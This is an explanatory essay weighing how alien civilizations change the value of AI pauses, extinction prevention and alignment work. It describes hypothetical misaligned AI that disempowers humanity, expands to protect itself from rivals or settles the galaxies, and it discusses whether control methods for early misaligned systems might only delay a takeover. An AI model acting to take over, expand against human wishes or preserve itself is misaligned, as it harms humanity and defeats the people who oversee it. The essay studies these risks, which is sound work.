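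Humanity might get its warning in time. Light from a civilization a billion light-years away that expanded at 99% of the speed of light would arrive about 10 million years before the civilization did. Humanity would get no warning if the aliens hid, which Ord describes how they could do by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer overtake their expansion.

Ord also examines the general case for speeding up in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He asks what humanity would gain over its whole history if every kind of progress came a year sooner. If something outside our control fixes the date of humanity's end, humanity skips a year at today's quality of life and gets an extra year at the final quality, which may be far higher. If progress itself brings about the end, the end also comes a year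 sooner, so humanity loses the skipped year and gets no extra year in return.

Meeting aliens resembles the outside deadline, except that it ends humanity's growth and not necessarily humanity. The aliens keep coming whatever we do, so starting earlier brings a lasting gain. In this sense rivals make speed more valuable, and the border formula gives the size of the effect. Misaligned AI is the other kind of ending, because building the dangerous system sooner brings the disaster sooner. Ord doesn't try to settle which kind is more likely. His analysis also concerns progress in all areas together, whereas a pause on AI that lets safety research continue changes the order of events and might prevent the disaster altogether.

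Waiting could even enlarge humanity's territory. Faster probes push the border outwards, and with a meeting a billion years away, a 20-year delay pays for itself if it makes them faster by one part in 50 million. (This stops working once probes are about as fast as physics allows.)

Other humans are the rivals who could take advantage of a short delay. A commenter on the blog post *To reduce astronomical waste* objects that waiting for better probes makes sense only for someone who can speak for everyone, because others with different values may launch first. Sandberg (2018) finds in *Space races* that when two groups of the same species race to settle the universe and can see each other's resources, the group with more resources completely shuts out the other. So a group that paused alone might lose everything. This is a good reason to want a pause that everyone joins, whether or not aliens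 exist.

### If only people alive now count

On a person-affecting view, the main harm of delay is that people die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. That is roughly 62 million a year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If aligned superintelligence would have saved all of them, and a death from old age is as bad as a death in an AI catastrophe, then a one-percentage-point reduction in risk offsets about 16 months of delay, compared with 4 million years in the middle case above.

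Aliens hardly affect this calculation. Even with the life expectancy of 1,400 years that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, almost nobody alive today would live to meet them in 200 million years. In 2003 he did consider that some people now living might survive long enough to enjoy the resources of space, and that this could be enormously valuable to them. But even 0.1% of the reachable universe would be one galaxy for every 400 people alive today, so getting a smaller share would matter much less to any of them than surviving to enjoy it.

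Long delays are seldom best in Bostrom's 2026 models. When safety research is slow, waiting achieves little, and when it is fast, the risk soon falls far enough to launch. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after the first capable systems exist, because researchers can then study them directly. He therefore often favours building those systems quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years.

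In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Replying to a similar complaint on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view.

His models also suggest that slowing aging would make waiting for safer AI less dangerous for people alive now. If medicine were about to slow age-related decline by 90%, a 50-year wait would add less risk of death than a ten-year wait at today's mortality rates.

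## What extinction and misaligned AI cost if aliens would use the space

If humanity goes extinct, aliens may eventually settle much of the space it would have reached first. They can't do this if misaligned AI has already settled that space. Both disasters fit Bostrom's definition of existential risk, but they are no longer equally large losses if humanity has alien neighbours.

### The value of a unit of space

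Suppose a unit of space is worth *h* in a good human future, *a* if aliens settle it, *m* if misaligned AI does, and nothing if it stays empty. After human extinction, aliens settle the fraction *r* of humanity's first-arrival share, so an average unit of it is worth *r* × *a*. Compared with a good human future,

- extinction loses *h* − *r* × *a* per unit of space
- misaligned AI that expands loses *h* − *m* per unit of space.

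If *h* = 1, *a* = 0.5, *m* = 0 and *r* = 0.64, the conservative estimate of the recovered share, then extinction loses 1 − (0.64 × 0.5) = 0.68 and misaligned AI loses 1. Misaligned AI is worse here because it keeps out aliens who would have done something worthwhile with the space. In general, it is worse than extinction whenever *m* is less than *r* × *a*.

The table shows the loss from extinction for other values of *a* and *r*. With *m* = 0, the loss from misaligned AI is 1 in every case.

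| Value of alien settlement (*a*) | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.64 | *r* = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as ours) | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 (as bad as ours is good) | 1.01 | 1.64 | 1.84 |

The column for 0.01 roughly represents someone who uses causal decision theory and doesn't count copies. For that person, aliens make almost no difference to the loss from extinction, whatever they are like.

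For a given *r*, the size of humanity's share doesn't affect how bad extinction is relative to misaligned AI. If humanity gets 5% of the reachable universe instead of all of it, the loss from extinction falls from 0.68 to 0.034 and the loss from misaligned AI falls from 1 to 0.05, so extinction is still 68% as bad.

### Does an AI takeover count as extinction?

The formula assumes that misaligned AI expands. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that in essentially all cases where AI disempowers humanity, the AI still expands into space. He concludes that AI safety is about who guides the future rather than whether there is one.

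Estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on whether an AI counts as a survivor. In March 2025 Toby Tremlett organised a written debate, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, on whether to prevent extinction or improve the futures in which we survive. One commenter, who counted AI as intelligent life, put the chance that intelligent life from Earth dies out this century at much less than 1%. MacAskill guessed a 1 to 5% chance of reaching a point of no return. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause on AI, put the risk at about 90% unless a global moratorium stops the development of superintelligence, because he doesn't think a rogue AI would count as life that matters morally.

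The cost to the wider universe depends on whether anything from Earth occupies the space. An AI that feels nothing and fills a million galaxies therefore belongs under *m*, even if nobody survives.

### What preventing extinction is still worth

The 2019 simulation that produced the 64% figure came with an estimate of how much aliens change the value of preventing extinction. If their civilizations are as valuable as ours, preventing extinction is worth 36% of what it would be if the space stayed empty without us. If they are half as valuable, the figure is about 70%, and if they do as much harm as we would do good, it is 164%. Making the human future better keeps its full value in all three cases because it takes no extra space from aliens.

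According to the same analysis, the smaller size of our future barely affects priorities, because estimates of how much the far future could contain already differ by tens of orders of magnitude.

These percentages compare aliens with the *expected* human future, which includes the chance that we fail, while the formula above compares them with a *good* human future. The difference matters if you are pessimistic about AI. Suppose that, if humanity avoids other disasters, it has a chance *p* of a good future and otherwise builds misaligned AI that expands. Survival is then worth *p* per unit of space, and extinction is worth 0.32 with the numbers used earlier. If *p* is below 32%, the universe as a whole is better off if we go extinct before building that AI.

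That conclusion depends on aliens being better at this than we are. If they face the same odds with their own AI and are otherwise as good as us, then *a* equals *p*, and preventing extinction is always worth 36% of *p* and never harmful. The calculation also leaves out everyone alive today, whom extinction would kill whether or not aliens used the space.

In *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* (2022), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that people who extend moral concern to chickens and shrimp should extend it to advanced aliens too. If life turns out to be common, he thinks they should put less effort into protecting humanity from existential risk and accept riskier paths in the hope of a better outcome. This makes some sense for risks that would leave the space free for aliens. But if we gamble on AI and lose, the AI could fill the space with something worthless and shut out the aliens who might have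 made up for our failure.

### Is human existence nearly neutral?

Maxime Riché takes the argument furthest. In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), he proposes that it may matter little whether humanity ever creates a civilization that settles space, compared with how good that civilization would be. He calls this the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, and it has two premises:

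- **Saturation:** other civilizations will claim most of the resources whether or not humanity does.
- **Similarity:** a civilization descended from humans would create about as much value per unit of resources as the others.

Riché estimates saturation at 84%, the recovered share, which depends on counting copies. He uses 90% for similarity, slightly below his best guess of 95 to 99%. Multiplying the two gives about 75%, so extinction would lose only about a quarter of the expected value of the human future.

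The second number is very uncertain. His 80% interval for the value of other civilizations relative to ours runs from a quarter to double. With an 84% recovered share, extinction would reduce expected value by 79% at the low end and increase it by 68% at the high end. The 75% figure is a midpoint in a range that includes both ordinary concern about extinction and the view that other civilizations would use the space better than we would.

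Riché then compares four ways to spend effort. He values an aligned civilization at 1 and a misaligned one at 0, and assumes that misaligned AI has a 50% chance of settling space. He also assumes that probabilities near 0 or 1 are harder to change than those in the middle. The table shows each option's value as a percentage of the best option's. Humanity has a 50% chance of aligning its AI in the optimistic case and a 1% chance in the pessimistic case.

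| Kind of work | Optimistic, no recovery | Optimistic, 75% recovery | Pessimistic, no recovery | Pessimistic, 75% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing nuclear and biological extinction | 56% | 14% | 26% | 6% |
| Making misaligned AI less likely to settle space | 0% | 56% | 0% | 19% |
| Making whatever civilization expands from Earth an aligned one | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Splitting effort between alignment and survival | 78% | 57% | 63% | 53% |

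Alignment ranks first in every column. The big changes are in the first two rows, where preventing extinction loses three-quarters of its value and keeping misaligned AI from spreading into space goes from worthless to competitive with the other options. Even so, Riché agreed with a commenter that aliens reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most, unless life is much more common than current estimates suggest.

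### Keeping failed AI at home

Riché suggests training early AI systems to actively prefer not to settle space. If they turn out to be aligned and still accept correction, people could later remove the preference. If alignment fails, the systems might keep the preference and leave the galaxies to others.

But developers will also train AI to obey people and not to overthrow them. If an AI takes over anyway, its training didn't control its values very well, so there is less reason to trust that it learned not to expand into space. It could also expand to protect itself from rivals, whatever its other goals.

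Riché gives other reasons why a misaligned AI might never leave Earth. Destroying humanity is easier than destroying it and surviving afterwards, because an AI may be able to do the intellectual work of an attack before machines can do the manual work that keeps it running. Developers may also train AI not to value its own survival. And rival AIs might fight so fast that they have little time to think, which would make them less capable than in slower conflicts.

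Riché therefore raises the possibility that methods for controlling early misaligned systems, and perhaps pauses, could do harm. They could prevent takeovers by weak AIs that would not have survived our extinction. If alignment got no easier, they might only delay takeover until an AI is strong enough to take the galaxies too. Riché thinks this is unlikely to make such work harmful overall. Early control also gives alignment research more time, and if that research succeeds, the argument no longer applies.

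### MacAskill and Ord on who would replace us

Two years earlier, MacAskill had raised much the same issue with Toby Ord. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* (2023) represents the value of humanity over time as a curve and measures the value of its future as the area underneath. MacAskill objected that this leaves out everyone who isn't human. He thought one could reasonably give a 90% chance that another technological species would evolve on Earth after us, and a 90% chance that aliens would settle the solar systems we would have settled, with similar value to ours. If those chances are independent, there is only a 1% chance that the space would go unused. Preventing extinction would then mostly change how the resources are used rather than whether anyone uses them.

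Ord replied that he thinks we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect. He still considered aliens plausible, and thought some of the ways civilizations might interact were simple enough to be worth analysing. His paper with Olson shows that SIA points towards a crowded universe, so his reply suggests that he doesn't treat SIA as decisive.

Even if there were no aliens, a successor species on Earth could settle nearly everything we would have settled, a few hundred million years late. In the 2025 symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubted that one would appear, because he found it plausible that evolution doesn't reliably lead to a culture that accumulates technology. A successor also wouldn't help if the disaster were an AI that stayed in control of Earth.

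(MacAskill's comments also include an estimate of the cost of delay. If we meet aliens in a billion years, he calculates, each year of delay loses about a millionth of the accessible resources to them. He doesn't show his working, and the border formula gives a loss more than 600 times smaller. Even on his figure, a 20-year pause would lose only 0.002%.)

### Are aliens likely to be as good as us?

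Riché treats humans and aliens as random draws from the same pool of civilizations that might settle space. Unless we know how we differ from the rest, and how that difference affects the far future, we should expect about the same value from each. If only certain kinds of species ever settle space, that selection may also make humans and aliens alike. A commenter asked whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much the same as letting aliens take over. Riché said it would not, because misaligned AI doesn't come from that pool. An alien civilization still has a chance of aligning its AI, whereas a misaligned AI exists only after that attempt has failed.

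Another objection was that people can steer the human future but not an alien one. Riché replied that the claim of similarity concerns expected value, not control. This is partly right, since aliens presumably have their own reformers. But he also conceded that the difference could become large for people who know what their actions will do, such as the operators who choose the values of the first superintelligence. Those are the people AI safety researchers most hope to help. If the researchers' work makes a good human future much more likely than a good alien one, the two futures don't have similar expected value.

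A 2022 essay on the alignment problem rejects the assumption that aliens would share our values. Its author expects a typical alien civilization to be much better than an empty universe, but guesses that it would fall short of a good human future by a large factor, because human values are complicated and a species with a different history is unlikely to share all of them. The author also gives only a 25 to 33% chance that many advanced alien species are conscious. He or she expects misaligned AI to be far worse than aliens, which would at least have evolved by a process like ours. The author repeatedly describes these estimates as rough personal guesses.

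If *a* is 0.01 and the recovered share is 64%, extinction loses 0.994 and misaligned AI loses 1, so aliens hardly change the loss from either disaster. According to the essay, a great deal is still at stake even with friendly neighbours, namely a sphere around Earth with a radius of about 250 million light-years, which is about as wide as Laniakea.

People who care mainly about suffering may rank these outcomes differently. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes Brian Tomasik, who thinks that humans are plausibly more compassionate than a random alien civilization, but that the minds we create might suffer in more of the ways we recognise as suffering. Aliens who share our values could be better than indifferent AI, or they could have more ways to produce what we most want to avoid. We can observe only one technological species, so it is hard to be confident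 either way.

Person-affecting views may treat distant aliens differently from future humans. In the symposium, Michael St Jules doubted that creating happy people is good for them, and wanted to focus on those who will exist anyway. MacAskill pointed out that almost anything we do changes *which* humans will exist in the distant future, so we can't really benefit particular ones. Distant aliens, however, will be the same individuals whatever we do today, so we can benefit them, for instance by leaving them our resources. St Jules mostly accepted the point about future humans, but noted that some person-affecting views still prefer better-off people to exist in place of worse-off ones.

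### When civilizations meet

So far, the formula assumes that each civilization keeps to its own territory. Cook relaxes this assumption in two deliberately simple models in the Center on Long-Term Risk report. In the first, civilizations fight a war over our future light cone. The winner gets the territory it could have reached if it had been alone, and the losers get nothing.

Such a war wastes space even if the fighting destroys nothing, because much of the losers' territory would be too far away for the winner to use. Cook finds that if war is likely enough, a total utilitarian who counts copies should act as if we have no neighbours, because far more good is possible if we have none.

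The other model is about trade and applies to an average utilitarian, who cares about average rather than total well-being. They would normally bet that we are alone, since our choices would then affect a larger fraction of everyone, but trade can reverse this. In one version of the model, trades that return more than is given up are available in 37% of the space held by aliens, and trades that return more than twice what is given up are available in 14%. In a more generous version, these figures are 90% and 82%. If trade is that profitable, civilizations can achieve much more through their neighbours than they could alone, and the average utilitarian should bet that aliens exist.

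Neither model predicts what would happen. The 2022 essay predicts little violence between advanced civilizations, because both sides would have reached the limits of technology and neither would have an easy way to destroy the other. They could do better by trading. For example, one might pay another to use the equivalent of anaesthetic on minds it was experimenting on. But the essay gives humanity only a 20% chance of keeping its territory if it never builds superintelligence. Like Naudé's argument, this is a reason to build superintelligence eventually, but not a reason to hurry.

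Cook thinks contact with aliens matters today mainly because of AI. We may hand control of the future to AI systems whose values and commitments become permanent, so it could be worth designing them now to avoid conflict with other civilizations. Hanson suggests we might influence the later mix of cultures, and that influence would depend on those systems too.

Contact could also make misaligned AI worse than the formula implies. Suppose it made all the other civilizations in the reachable universe 1% less valuable, with *a* = 0.5. If humanity's share is 5%, the damage to others is about a tenth of the loss within our own territory. If the share is 0.1%, the damage is about five times that loss. A hostile AI probably couldn't reach most of the others because its nearest neighbours would be in the way, but its behaviour towards them matters more the smaller our share is.

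Magnus Vinding made a similar case in a 2024 essay that *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes. He argues that impartial AI safety should give strong weight to our effects on other civilizations, which people who focus only on human survival will probably neglect. He proposes studying how to prepare AI for encounters with other civilizations, and approaching those encounters with humility and a willingness to learn. A commenter doubted that we will ever know whether our influence on aliens makes the future better or worse. Vinding agreed that we may seldom do much better than chance, but thought it would be a strange coincidence if the considerations on each side always balanced exactly.
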